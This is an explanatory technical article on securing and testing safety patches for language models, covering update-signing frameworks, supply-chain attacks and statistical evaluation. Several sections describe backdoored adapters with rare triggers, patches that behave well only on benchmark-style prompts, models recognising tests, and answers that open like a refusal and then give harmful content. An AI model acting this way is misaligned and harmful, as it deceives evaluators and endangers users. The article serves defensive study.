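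Jia Tan's signatures on the releases were genuine. Comparing the release archive with the public repository would have revealed the script that activated the backdoor, because it was only in the archive. The rest of the backdoor was in the repository, in compressed files that Jia Tan had presented as test data. People rarely read such files because they look like random numbers.

A patch consists almost entirely of numbers like these. If a contributor spent two years writing good safety examples for Medsafe Lab and then became its release manager, a malicious patch from that person would have the right signature and come from someone with a good reputation. Repeating the training would expose a backdoor added outside the recorded process, but not one that came from the training data.

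### What does not carry over to weights

Patches have some advantages over npm packages. The ChainDrop worm depended on npm running a package's script during installation. A patch in the safetensors format needs no such script and can't run one, so a worm could not spread through the weights alone. npm version 12, which GitHub announced in June 2026, blocks install scripts unless the user approves them.

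Patches also have few dependencies. By Snyk's count, keyv had almost 620 million downloads in the month before the attack, largely because other packages load it automatically. Many were repeat downloads by the same users or automated systems, so the total isn't a count of computers at risk. A LoRA adapter normally depends on one base model, and installing it doesn't also install other people's patches. Someone can merge a bad patch into a new model and publish that, but it would spread much more slowly than a bad package.

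The software that loads a patch has no such advantage. The company may check its 40 MB adapter thoroughly and then install PEFT and its dependencies from PyPI. An attack on any of these packages could give the attacker control of the server, regardless of what the patch contains.

The biggest disadvantage is that readers can't learn anything from looking at a new version of a patch. Joe Desimone, of the security company Elastic, caught the axios compromise with an experimental tool that used AI to read the differences between package versions. A person or an AI system can likewise see that fifteen extra lines in guardrails-ai are suspicious. But when Medsafe Lab retrains its adapter, nearly all of the 20 million numbers change, even if the training data contains nothing harmful. Publishing the training data would restore some of the protection that comes from reading the changes.

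A backdoored patch would probably also go unnoticed for longer. The 2026 malware started stealing credentials as soon as it ran, and researchers found it within minutes or hours. Waiting a few days before installing new releases would have protected users from those attacks, but not from event-stream or xz, which stayed hidden for weeks. People discovered those two because event-stream triggered an unexpected warning and xz slowed logins. A backdoored adapter takes as long to run as a clean one of the same rank and produces no warnings, so someone would have to notice a bad answer and suspect the patch.

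### Which check would have helped

None of these checks would have worked in every case. The table separates the two stages of ChainDrop because they exploited different weaknesses.

| Case | Weak point | Check that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack, 2026 | An outsider's code reached the release run through a shared cache | Rebuilding from source, or an alert when a failed run publishes a package |
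| guardrails-ai, 2026 | A stolen access token exposed the publishing secrets | Comparison with the previous version |
| ChainDrop, first 11 packages, 2026 | Attackers controlled the maintainer's GitHub account | A second person's approval of source changes |
| ChainDrop, other 433 packages, 2026 | Stolen tokens could publish without a second login factor | A second factor for every release |
| event-stream, 2018 | The author gave publishing rights to a stranger | An alert about the new maintainer, and comparison of the added package with its source |
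| xz, 2024 | A trusted maintainer was malicious | Comparison of the release archive with the repository |

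## What must an update system add to signatures?

A signature remains valid after the maker discovers that the signed file is harmful. An update system also has to tell users which version is current, which versions the maker has withdrawn and what each version is meant to work with. Designs that do most of this have existed since 2010, and one of them secures updates for millions of cars. Safety patches seem to have no comparable system, and the usual file format for adapters doesn't require makers to name the base model.

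### Old files with valid signatures

In *A Look In the Mirror*, Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008) describe how they invented a company called Lockdown Hosting, along with its administrator, and rented a server for $200 a month. In 2008 they used the company's name to offer to run mirrors for five Linux distributions. A mirror is a server that hands out copies of a project's files to reduce the load on the project's own servers. All five distributions accepted, and computers belonging to military and government bodies were among those that downloaded software from the new mirrors.

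A malicious mirror cannot alter a signed package unnoticed, because it has no signing key. But it can serve an old package with a security flaw that the project has since fixed, because the old signature is still valid. The University of Arizona's research summary *Attacks on Package Managers* describes signed packages as "essentially trusted forever".

The researchers served only correct files. They used 13 days of requests to one mirror to estimate what an attacker could have done with 25 old package versions that had known flaws. The estimate depended on how the installation program used signatures.

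| What the program let an attacker do | Computers compromised in 13 days (estimate) |
|---|---|
| Install anything, or slip a flawed package into any installation | About 3,600 |
| Combine old packages from different dates | About 900 |
| Serve one complete old state of the collection | Under 500 |
| None of these, because the signed list of packages had a date and expired | 0 |

The two middle figures are upper limits because most programs refuse to replace an installed package with an older one, and the mirror's records did not show which requests came from new installations.

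A company that downloads models through a mirror, or from an internal copy of a hub, is exposed in the same way. Three kinds of attack need nothing but genuine files:

- In a rollback attack, the attacker offers a version older than one the user has already seen.
- In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the version the user already has, so the user never learns of a newer one.
- In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker combines files that the maker never meant people to use together.

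Medsafe Lab's signature on its patch covers the adapter and its configuration together, so nobody can combine the adapter from one release with the configuration from another. It doesn't protect against the other two attacks, because nothing in it shows whether the patch is still current.

### The Update Framework

Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, designed The Update Framework (TUF) on the assumption that attackers will steal at least one key. TUF divides the signing among four roles. Each role has its own keys and signs its own list. If Medsafe Lab used it, the roles would be:

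- **Root** signs the list of keys that belong to each role, and the number of them that must sign. The lab keeps the root keys offline and rarely uses them.
- **Targets** signs the list of available patches, with the size and digest of each file.
- **Snapshot** signs a list of the current version number of every targets list. The 2010 paper calls this role "release".
- **Timestamp** signs a short statement containing the digest of the latest snapshot list. A program does this automatically, perhaps once a day.

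The lab can delegate signing to others, so there can be several targets lists. For example, it could let a children's hospital sign patches about doses for children and nothing else. The lab's own list would then name the hospital's keys and the files they may sign for. The lab can end the arrangement by signing a new list that leaves the hospital out.

The company needs a genuine copy of the root list to begin with, and TUF does not help it find one. After that, its update program goes through the same steps at every check:

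1. It fetches any newer root lists, one version at a time. Enough of the old keys and enough of the new keys must have signed each one.
2. It fetches the timestamp and rejects it if it has expired or has a lower number than the last one.
3. It fetches the snapshot list and compares its digest with the one in the timestamp.
4. It fetches the targets list and checks that its version number is the one in the snapshot list.
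5. It downloads the patch and checks its size and digest.

Every list has an expiry date. According to The Update Framework's *Security*, trust "should expire if it is not renewed". Samuel and colleagues suggest that a timestamp last a day or two if mirrors copy the files daily, while a root list can last for years. An attacker who controls the network can still block updates, but the company will find out when the timestamp expires.

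TUF lets each application decide what to do when its list has expired and it cannot fetch a new one. The update program should keep the installed safety patch running and alert someone. If it switched the patch off, an attacker could remove the protection just by blocking the connection. The program also needs a reliable clock, because an attacker who can set the clock back can make an expired list look current.

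The rollback check lets someone who briefly controls the lab's keys block later updates by publishing a list with an enormous version number. Users' programs will then reject the lab's real updates as too old. To recover, the lab replaces the timestamp and snapshot keys through the root list. Under The Update Framework's specification, programs then delete their stored timestamp and snapshot lists.

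Samuel and colleagues worked out what a thief could do with each set of keys, assuming the thief can also answer users' requests for updates:

| Stolen keys | What the thief can do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide new patches until another list expires |
| Snapshot, targets, or both | Nothing yet |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Hide new patches, and combine lists from different dates |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Publish a malicious patch |
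| Root | Anything |

Stolen targets keys are more dangerous than the table suggests. A small lab will probably run the timestamp and snapshot roles on the same server, so one intrusion would expose the keys for both. The intruder would then need only the targets keys to get users to install a malicious patch. For this reason, the specification forbids automated signing for any role that users ultimately rely on for the files they install. Under that rule, malware in a release script, as in the TanStack attack, could have built a bad package but not approved it.

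### How much a threshold helps

A role can require signatures from several keys. Suppose Medsafe Lab gives targets keys to five people and requires three signatures, and each key has a 5% chance of theft in a year, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets at least three is

P = 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116, or about 0.12%

Suppose a lab needs signatures from any three of its five keys to publish an update, and each key independently has a 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that an attacker gets at least three keys is 10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵, or about 0.12%, where 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four keys out of five. With a single key, the risk would be 5%, about 43 times higher. The lab can also lose any two keys and still publish.

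But the thefts are unlikely to be independent. The five people may use the same password manager, or work on laptops that one administrator controls. A 1% chance of one event exposing all five keys would raise the total risk to about 1.1%, nearly ten times the calculated figure. Keys can also share a technical flaw. In 2008 the Linux distribution Debian found that its version of a common security library had been producing predictable keys, so five keys made with it would all have been weak. Samuel and colleagues recommend making keys with different software and storing them on separate systems, because keys stored together protect no better than one key. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* suggests keeping one key on paper in a bank vault.

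People are also a weak point. If three signers approve whatever the release manager sends them, an attacker only has to deceive the release manager or become one, as Jia Tan did with xz.

A group of two could require both signatures, which Samuel and colleagues consider the minimum for any protection. On the same assumptions, the risk is 0.25%. But if the group loses one of its two root keys, it can no longer sign a root list that users' programs will accept.

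Small groups could leave most of this work to a hub. Samuel and colleagues built a prototype for PyPI in which the registry held the main roles and delegated each of its roughly 8,000 libraries to that library's developer. The snapshot list was 460 KB compressed, about as much as the installer of the time already downloaded at each run. A patch maker on such a hub would manage only their own key. But the hub could assign the maker's patches to a different key, so users would again depend on the hub.

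### Uptane and parts that must match

A modern car contains many small computers, and new software for the brakes may not work with old software for the sensors. Uptane, a vehicle update standard that builds on TUF, therefore defines mix-and-match attacks more broadly, to include installing genuine but incompatible versions of software.

Uptane uses two repositories:

- The Image repository holds the software, along with signed lists of it. People control this repository and change it fairly rarely.
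- The Director repository has an inventory of every car. It works out which versions belong together in a particular car and signs the instructions automatically.

The car's main computer reports what is installed, and accepts an update only if both repositories give the same size and digest for it. An intruder who takes over the Director repository can therefore choose among genuine versions but cannot add a new one. To limit that choice, the signed lists should also state which hardware each version fits and include a counter that goes up with every release. The car can then refuse brake software meant for another car model, or last year's version.

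A running model is also made up of parts: a base model, one or more patches, a chat template and often some form of compression. But nobody keeps an inventory of these parts, because Medsafe Lab doesn't know who has downloaded its patch, and the company may not want to tell outsiders which models it runs. The company's own update program would have to do the Director's job by identifying the parts on its server and comparing them with the combinations the lab has tested.

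### What the signed record should contain

TUF has room for this information. Its targets list has a "custom" field for each file, which can hold dependencies and requirements, and the signature covers it. Morphir's *Tool release metadata v1* shows a software project already adding its own fields in this way. For the second version of Medsafe Lab's patch, the record might be:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
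| Patch | Medicines, version 2, adapter digest e2f6… |
| Replaces | Version 1, digest 9b41…, withdrawn |
| Base model | Digest 7f20… |
| Scale | 2 |
| Chat template | Digest 18bd… |
| Compression | None (16 bits per weight) |
| Other patches | None |

An update must identify its base model by digest because different files can share a name. The adapter will usually load on another base with matrices of the same size, but nobody has tested the result.

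The scale multiplies BA, the change that the adapter makes to the weights W. In the usual formula

W(patched) = W + (α / r) × BA

r is the rank and α is a number the maker chooses. With α = 16 and r = 8, the scale is 2. Setting α to 8 would halve the patch's effect.

If the lab trained the patch with one chat template and the company uses another, the model receives prompts in a different format from those it learned to refuse.

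Compression can erase part of a patch. Suppose merging the adapter changes a weight from 0.50 to 0.51, and the company then compresses the model by rounding each weight to the nearest 0.1. Both values become 0.5, so the change is lost.

The record also has to list other patches because, as Arif and colleagues' prefixes showed, two good ones can cancel each other out.

### What adapter files record today

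Most LoRA adapters use the format of PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library. *PEFT checkpoint format* shows a configuration file with the base model's name, a field for that model's version, the rank and α. These cover part of what the record needs, but the page's examples have no digest of the base model and no field for the chat template, compression or other patches.

Makers can also leave out most of the format's fields, because it requires only the adapter's type and the layers the adapter changes. If α is missing, PEFT uses its default of 8, so a patch trained with 16 would run at half strength. The version field is empty in both of the page's examples, and according to comments in Hugging Face's code, PEFT will then load whatever version of the base is current. In one of PEFT's tests, the same adapter settings give different outputs on two versions of a base model. At least one published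 adapter has neither a name nor a version for its base.

Entering an exact version identifier works much better, because the loader then fetches that version. But this doesn't help if the company applies the adapter to a copy of the base model already on its disk, since the file contains no digest to check that copy against.

Learned prefixes are even easier to apply to the wrong model. The prefix-specific settings in Hugging Face's *Configuration* are the number of rows, the length of each row and the number of layers in the base model. A prefix with rows of 4,096 numbers will fit the input of any model with embeddings of that length.

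Some mismatches, such as matrices of different sizes, cause an error when the adapter loads, but others don't. The blog post *The Adapter Compatibility Cliff* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes users whose adapters loaded without an error but didn't change the model's outputs, because the software had silently discarded the adapters' weights. If this happened with a safety patch, the company would believe it had fixed the assistant when nothing had changed.

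### Replaying patch 1

Suppose Medsafe Lab runs such a feed. Each day it signs a new numbered timestamp, which expires after two days. The lab publishes patch 1 on day 1, and the company installs it. On day 9 a user reports that the patched assistant refuses to tell a parent what to do about a child who has swallowed some tablets. On day 10 the lab withdraws patch 1 and publishes patch 2.

An attacker controls the mirror the company uses and wants to keep the harmful patch in service, or at least make the new one fail, while sending only genuine files.

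| What the attacker sends | What the company's program finds |
|---|---|
| Day 9's lists, after the company has seen day 10's | Timestamp 9 is lower than 10, so it rejects them |
| Day 9's lists, before the company has seen day 10's | Nothing wrong until day 11, when the timestamp expires |
| The new timestamp and snapshot with the old targets list | The targets list is version 1, but the snapshot requires version 2 |
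| The patch 1 file under patch 2's name | The digest is 9b41… instead of e2f6… |
| Patch 2 with an older official version of the base | The base's digest is not 7f20… |

The freeze attack in the second row gains the attacker about a day. A new user who first connects on day 12 has no earlier timestamp to compare with, but the expiry date protects them too, because day 9's timestamp is no longer valid.

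TUF's standard checks would miss the swapped base in the last row because the base comes from its developer's repository, and TUF does not combine signed lists from separate repositories. Users can detect the swap only by comparing the base with the digest in the lab's record.

However, a strict rule about the base would shut out many honest users. Anyone who has fine-tuned a model on their own data has a base that no patch maker has seen, so its digest won't match. The program could instead respond to a mismatch by requiring the user to test the patch with their base. After testing, the user can record their base's digest as accepted, and the program will still detect if someone later replaces that base.

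### Withdrawing a patch

Older update systems were weak at withdrawing trust. In August 2008 an intruder used the signing system of Red Hat, a Linux company, to sign malicious versions of a remote-login program. Red Hat believed that the signing key was safe, but Samuel and colleagues write that there was no secure way to make users' computers stop trusting the signed files.

With TUF, Medsafe Lab can remove patch 1 from its targets list, and programs that receive the new list won't install it. Removing it doesn't affect users who already have the patch, because TUF only delivers files. The lab's record therefore needs an explicit withdrawal notice that gives the reason and advises users what to do.

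The advice matters because removing a safety patch brings back the fault it repaired. If patch 1 has a backdoor, the company should unload it at once, even if that means taking the assistant offline. If the patch only makes the assistant refuse too much, keeping it until patch 2 arrives may be safer than going back to dangerous answers about medicines.

The company also has to be able to remove the patch. A separately loaded adapter is easy to unload. But Hugging Face warns that an adapter merged into the model with PEFT's usual command can't be separated from it again, so the company will need a copy of the old weights. Uptane similarly recommends that a car's computer back up its working software before an update. A withdrawal notice won't reach people who downloaded a merged model from someone else and don't know that it contains the patch.

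If patch 2 turns out worse than patch 1, the lab may want users to go back, but a program that only accepts higher version numbers will refuse the old release. The lab can instead publish the patch 1 file again as version 3. The bytes and the digest stay the same, but a new signed record shows that the lab chose this version.

### When the authentic update does the damage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a new configuration file for its Windows software. The file referred to a 21st input value, but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers failed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing on startup, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

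CrowdStrike's faulty file was authentic and current, so TUF would have delivered it. The fault did so much damage because CrowdStrike had sent the file to everyone at once. The company later began to release such files in stages.

Medsafe Lab could release a patch gradually without knowing who its users are. Each user's program picks a random number from 1 to 100 and keeps it. The lab's signed record includes a percentage, and the program installs the patch only if its number is at or below that percentage. The lab starts at 1%, which would be about 20 of 2,000 users, and raises the percentage as long as nobody reports trouble.

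A staged release works best for faults that people notice. A crash is obvious, but a customer who gets a bad answer about a medicine may never find out. If the 20 early users each handle 500 conversations a day, a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 will appear about once a day across all of them, and somebody has to recognise it. Early users would need to compare refusals and complaints before and after the patch. The company can also stage the release internally by sending 5% of its conversations to the patched assistant and comparing them with the rest.

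A staged release will rarely expose a backdoor, since the attacker can keep the trigger unused until everyone has the patch.

### Waiting or installing at once

A user who waits a few days before installing may avoid a malicious release, but keeps the original fault for longer. Let h be the harm the fault does each day, d the number of days, H the harm a bad patch would do, and p the chance that the patch is bad and that the wait would reveal it. Waiting makes sense if

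p × H > d × h

Suppose the company's assistant gives two dangerous answers a day, so waiting three days to install the patch allows six more. If there is a 1% chance that the wait exposes a patch that would have done as much harm as 1,000 dangerous answers, waiting prevents the equivalent of 10 on average. That is more than six, so the company should wait. These numbers are invented, and a real company could only guess at the probability p and the harm H.

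Publishing the patch can change whether the company should wait to install it, because a fix shows people where the flaw is. Uptane describes attackers who compare two versions of a car's software to find out what the new one repaired. A model patch's description identifies the fault, and anyone can compare the model's answers with and without the patch. If this leads people to provoke 10 dangerous answers a day instead of two, a three-day wait would allow 30, and the company should install the patch at once.

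The lab could mark urgent patches in its signed record so that programs skip the wait. A thief with enough keys would mark a malicious patch as urgent too, so the lab might require four of its five signatures for that mark instead of three. Until the company trusts the patch, it can also pass questions about medicines to a member of staff, which doesn't depend on anyone's signature.

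## How can a user test whether a patch does what it claims?

A user can test a patch by giving the same prompts to the model with and without it and comparing the answers. A few hundred prompts are usually enough to show that a common fault has become rarer, but they can't show that a rare fault is gone. Ordinary prompts will also almost never set off a backdoor with an unusual trigger. The user also has to test the exact files and settings that customers will use, because compression alone has cut one model's refusals of harmful requests by 68 percentage points.

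### Five sets of prompts

Suppose the company is testing Medsafe Lab's patch against dangerous answers about medicines. It sends every prompt to the assistant with and without the patch and keeps everything else the same, including the chat template and the assistant's standing instructions. It should decide beforehand which results would make it reject the patch.

| Set | Example | What counts against the patch |
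|---|---|---|
| The claimed repair | Requests for dangerous advice about medicines | Little or no fall in dangerous answers |
| New attack styles | The same requests spread over several messages | The dangerous answers come back |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | A parent asks how many tablets would endanger a toddler | More refusals |
| General ability | Refund questions, a public exam | More wrong answers |
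| Unrelated safety | Requests for another customer's address | New failures |

The second set matters because patch makers often test with the same kinds of prompt they trained on. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over several messages, is one source of less familiar prompts.

### Counting the changed answers

Suppose the company has 500 prompts in the first set. The base model gives a dangerous answer to 120 of them and the patched model to 30, so the failure rate falls from 24% to 6%. Sorting the prompts by both results shows more than the totals do:

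| | Patched model safe | Patched model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model safe** | 375 | 5 |
| **Base model fails** | 95 | 25 |

The patch fixed 95 answers and broke five. McNemar's test uses only these 100 changed answers. If the patch made no difference overall, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, gives the usual formula, where b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction:

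χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (95 − 5)² / (95 + 5) = 81

By chance alone, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a result of 81. A hundred fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 95 to 5 less than once in 10²¹ attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is about 14 to 22 percentage points.

Smaller effects are much less certain. If the patch had fixed 20 answers and broken 10, the failure rate would still have fallen, but 30 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about one time in ten. With fewer than six changed answers, the exact version of the test can't reach the usual 5% threshold even if every change is an improvement. A company whose model rarely fails therefore needs to test with more prompts or harder ones.

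### The five new failures

The test shows that the patch helps on balance, but not why five answers got worse. Those five are the most informative part of the results. They could be noise, a side effect of the training or a sign of a backdoor.

The five new failures are quite likely to be noise. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small chat models with 8-bit copies of themselves, which should behave almost identically. The judged result changed for 3% to 10% of prompts, in both directions, while the overall rates hardly moved. An ordinary test should be steadier, because Kaya forced each reply to begin in a compliant way, which leaves many answers on the edge between refusing and complying. Still, five failures among 380 previously safe answers is only 1.3%.

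The company can investigate them in four steps:

1. Read the five answers, in case the judge made a mistake.
2. Run each prompt 20 times on both models. If the base model sometimes fails too, the patch may not be the cause.
3. Look for something the five prompts share, such as a medicine, a phrase or a language.
4. Write new prompts with and without that feature, and test both models again.

Suppose all five mention the same medicine, which appears in only 10 of the 500 prompts. The chance that five prompts picked at random would all mention it is about one in a billion. But someone who searches five prompts for a shared feature will usually find one, so the new prompts in step 4 are the real test.

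### Refusing harmless requests

The third set measures over-refusal. XSTest, the best-known benchmark for this, has 250 safe prompts. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that XSTest pairs safe prompts containing alarming words, such as "kill a process" on a computer, with unsafe prompts. A model that reacts only to the words will refuse the safe prompts.

The same statistics apply. Suppose the base model refuses 10 of 250 harmless requests and the patched model refuses 22, because the patch added 14 refusals and removed two. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time, so the patch has almost certainly made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests.

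Whether that is acceptable depends on what customers ask. If 100 of every 10,000 medicine questions are harmful, the patch would prevent 18 dangerous answers and cause about 475 extra refusals at the rates above. The real number of extra refusals should be much lower, because most customer questions look less suspicious than these test prompts. The company can measure it by also testing the patch on a random sample of ordinary customer questions.

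Without harmless requests in the test, a model that simply refuses more often can appear safer. One of Kaya's compressed Llama models complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had not become better at distinguishing them from real jailbreaks.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the patched model passes 300 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

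(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the approximate limit, so getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. If the assistant answers 500 medicine questions a day, a failure rate just under 1% would still mean almost five dangerous answers a day.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 300 prompts are really 100 requests in three wordings each, the limit could be closer to 3%. The result also doesn't carry over to kinds of request the company didn't try.

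Backdoors are much harder to find this way. If a random test has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the trigger, the chance that 10,000 tests hit it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01, or about 1%

For a 95% chance of hitting a trigger that occurs in one in a million inputs, a user would need to run about three million random tests, which takes 35 days at one test a second. Many triggers are rarer than that. Random testing therefore can't replace methods that look for the trigger itself or inspect the weights, even though those methods have limits.

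### When the judge is wrong

Few users can read thousands of answers, so most researchers have another language model judge them. The judge's errors can make a patch look less effective than it is. Suppose a judge misses 20% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If a patch cut the true failure rate from 24% to 6%, the measured rate would fall only from 23% to 9.5%.

It is worse if the judge makes different mistakes on the two models. This is a particular risk with safety patches because they change how a model words its answers. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined the kind of data developers use to train safety judges. In one data set, none of the replies to harmful prompts combined refusal wording with harmful content, and in another, 114 out of about 43,000 did. A judge trained on such data may learn to treat an apology as a sign of a safe answer. A patch that taught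 the model to apologise and then give the harmful answer anyway could get a very good score.

Similarly, the judge in Kaya's study found harm in 21.1% of one model's answers, but Kaya read the answers and found it in 38.3%. Many answers opened like a refusal and then began to comply, and the test's 128-token limit cut them off at about that point. When testing, the company should let the assistant write answers as long as those it writes in normal use.

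Judges also make the opposite mistake and flag harmless answers as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers to harmful requests, and attackers had disguised most of the requests. One judge had flagged all of these answers as harmful, but people agreed about only 1,437 of them, by the paper's counts (its percentages seem to be reversed). On a balanced selection, four other judges did little better than chance. The sample makes judges look worse than in everyday use, because it leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge gets right. But the answers it includes determine whether an attack counts as successful.

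Asking several judges doesn't solve the problem. For some kinds of request, the judges in that study agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

Judges may also refuse to assess some answers. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge refused a quarter of the items in one task, while another refused none. If the company's judge won't assess some answers about overdoses, dropping those answers would remove the most important cases from the results.

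Detecting refusals is easier than detecting harm. In *DDOR* (2026), a small model disagreed with human experts about whether an answer was a refusal in only six of 400 cases. The over-refusal results are therefore probably more reliable than the results on harmful requests.

Kaya's labelling method is a good compromise for the harmful requests. A person reads every pair of answers that the judge marked differently, plus a random sample of the rest, without knowing which model wrote each answer. In the worked example, this is the 100 changed pairs and perhaps 50 others, or 300 answers, which takes five hours at a minute each. A larger sample of the unchanged pairs would be better, because Kaya's small one left wide margins of error. The company should publish or at least record the judge's error rates, as *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) does for each topic and model, using 600 human-labelled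 answers.

### Different answers on different days

Most assistants choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four models 20 times each, at four temperatures. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts got different verdicts on different runs, depending on the model. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick the most likely word, 5% to 12% did. Some of that variation came from the judge that gave the verdicts.

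Testing one answer per prompt is nearly enough at temperature zero, where the verdict matched the one from many samples 98.7% of the time for a Llama model. At temperature 1, it matched only 90.3% of the time. Larsen recommends three answers per prompt at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

For a safety test, the company should count every dangerous answer instead of taking the majority verdict for each prompt. A prompt that gets a dangerous answer one time in ten would be rated safe by majority, but someone who asks it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. The statistics should still treat each prompt as one test, because repeated answers to the same prompt are not independent.

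Random variation can also make a patch look more effective than it is if someone tests it only on prompts that the base model failed last week. Some of those failures happened by chance, so the base model would pass a few of those prompts today without any patch. The company has to run both the base model and the patched model again on the same prompts.

Training is partly random too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned models several times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the seed. If Medsafe Lab retrains its patch with the same data and settings, the company still has to test the new version.

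### Public benchmarks and their faults

Public benchmarks save work and let users compare results, but the most popular ones are dated. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that more than 45% of the 520 prompts in AdvBench are near-copies of others. It also found that AdvBench and HarmBench rely on blunt wording that real attackers rarely use, such as asking how to do something "without getting caught". When Golchin and Wetter removed such wording but kept the harmful aim, the average attack success rate on AdvBench across ten models rose from 3.9% to 87.5%. A patch that taught a model to react to blunt wording could do well on either benchmark but give little protection.

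Some labels are wrong as well. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) checked four disputed answers to harmless prompts in JailbreakBench and found that three were explicit refusals labelled "no refusal".

| Benchmark | What it contains | Known fault |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 harmful requests | Many near-copies, blunt wording |
| HarmBench | 400 harmful requests | Blunt wording, some near-copies |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests | Some wrong refusal labels |
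| SORRY-Bench | 440 requests in 44 categories | Treats some requests for medical advice as unsafe to answer |
| WildJailbreak | Jailbreaks, and harmless requests in the same style | Some of the "harmful" prompts are mild |
| XSTest | Safe prompts with alarming words, and unsafe counterparts | A few ambiguous cases, such as questions about privacy |
| MultiBreak | Attacks over several messages | Its two main judges err in different directions |

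The fault in SORRY-Bench could mislead the company in particular. Fraser and colleagues list "potentially unqualified advice", including medical advice, among the benchmark's four main areas of risk. A patch that stopped the assistant from discussing medicines at all would improve the assistant's score in that area. MedSafetyBench, a set of harmful medical requests, is a better test of the claimed repair.

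Public prompts also leak into training data. Young tested ten guard models, which are programs that block harmful requests, on public prompts and on 145 new ones. The model with the best overall score fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The new prompts may have been harder, because they often disguised their purpose with business or research language, but another model lost only 6.5 points on them. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that an attack detector got a perfect score on a benchmark that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on 200 prompts that were new to it.

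### Models that recognise a test

Test results are a poor guide if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open-weight models to tell test conversations from real ones. The best reached an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people, and models with up to two billion weights were close to guessing. A model's activations may also reflect the difference when its output doesn't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) detected the difference in the activations of all six models it studied, and the signal grew stronger during fine-tuning.

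Nayan and colleagues then added a sentence to harmful requests and measured how often 35 models complied. The average compliance rate was 18.0% for the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it stressed that the situation was real. So the models may have been reacting to any sign that the answer mattered, rather than specifically to signs of a test. The effect also varied widely between models, and one of these sentences cut a single model's compliance by 44 percentage points.

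When a model seems to recognize a test, it is often recognizing only the format. When the researchers separated the two kinds of recognition, they found that several models classified anything in benchmark style as a test. The company can remove that clue by writing its prompts the way customers write, with order numbers and spelling mistakes, and sending them through the same system as real messages.

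This precaution also helps against a dishonest maker. A patch could contain a backdoor that makes the model behave well when a prompt looks like a benchmark and badly otherwise. Public benchmarks would not expose it, but a few dozen realistic prompts probably would.

### Testing the compressed model

Ordinary quality checks don't show whether a compressed model has become less safe. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models in 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, text quality stayed the same or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points. The table shows some of these nine, with changes in percentage points. AWQ and GPTQ are common methods of compressing weights to 4 bits, and Q3_K_S is a roughly 3-bit GGUF format.

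| Model and format | Change in text quality | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

The popular GGUF format Q4_K_M did much better. It changed judged refusals by at most 2.7 points in any of the six models, and Kaya found no shift in the two models tested with it. But the number of bits is a poor predictor of these changes. Another 4-bit format made Kaya's Qwen model more likely to continue a harmful reply, by 6.2 points, but made the Llama model more cautious. All of these models had at most about seven billion weights, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

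Compression can affect other kinds of safety too. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that 6% to 21% of test items that had shown no bias became biased at 3 bits.

Neither Kaya nor Kadadekar compressed a patched model. The closest evidence concerns unlearning, a type of repair that removes specific information from a model. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a finding that up to 83% of the removed information can come back after compression. Compression could plausibly weaken a safety patch in the same way, so the company should run its prompts on the base and patched models, each with and without compression. If the patch works at full precision but not after compression, the company can try a different compression format before giving up on it.

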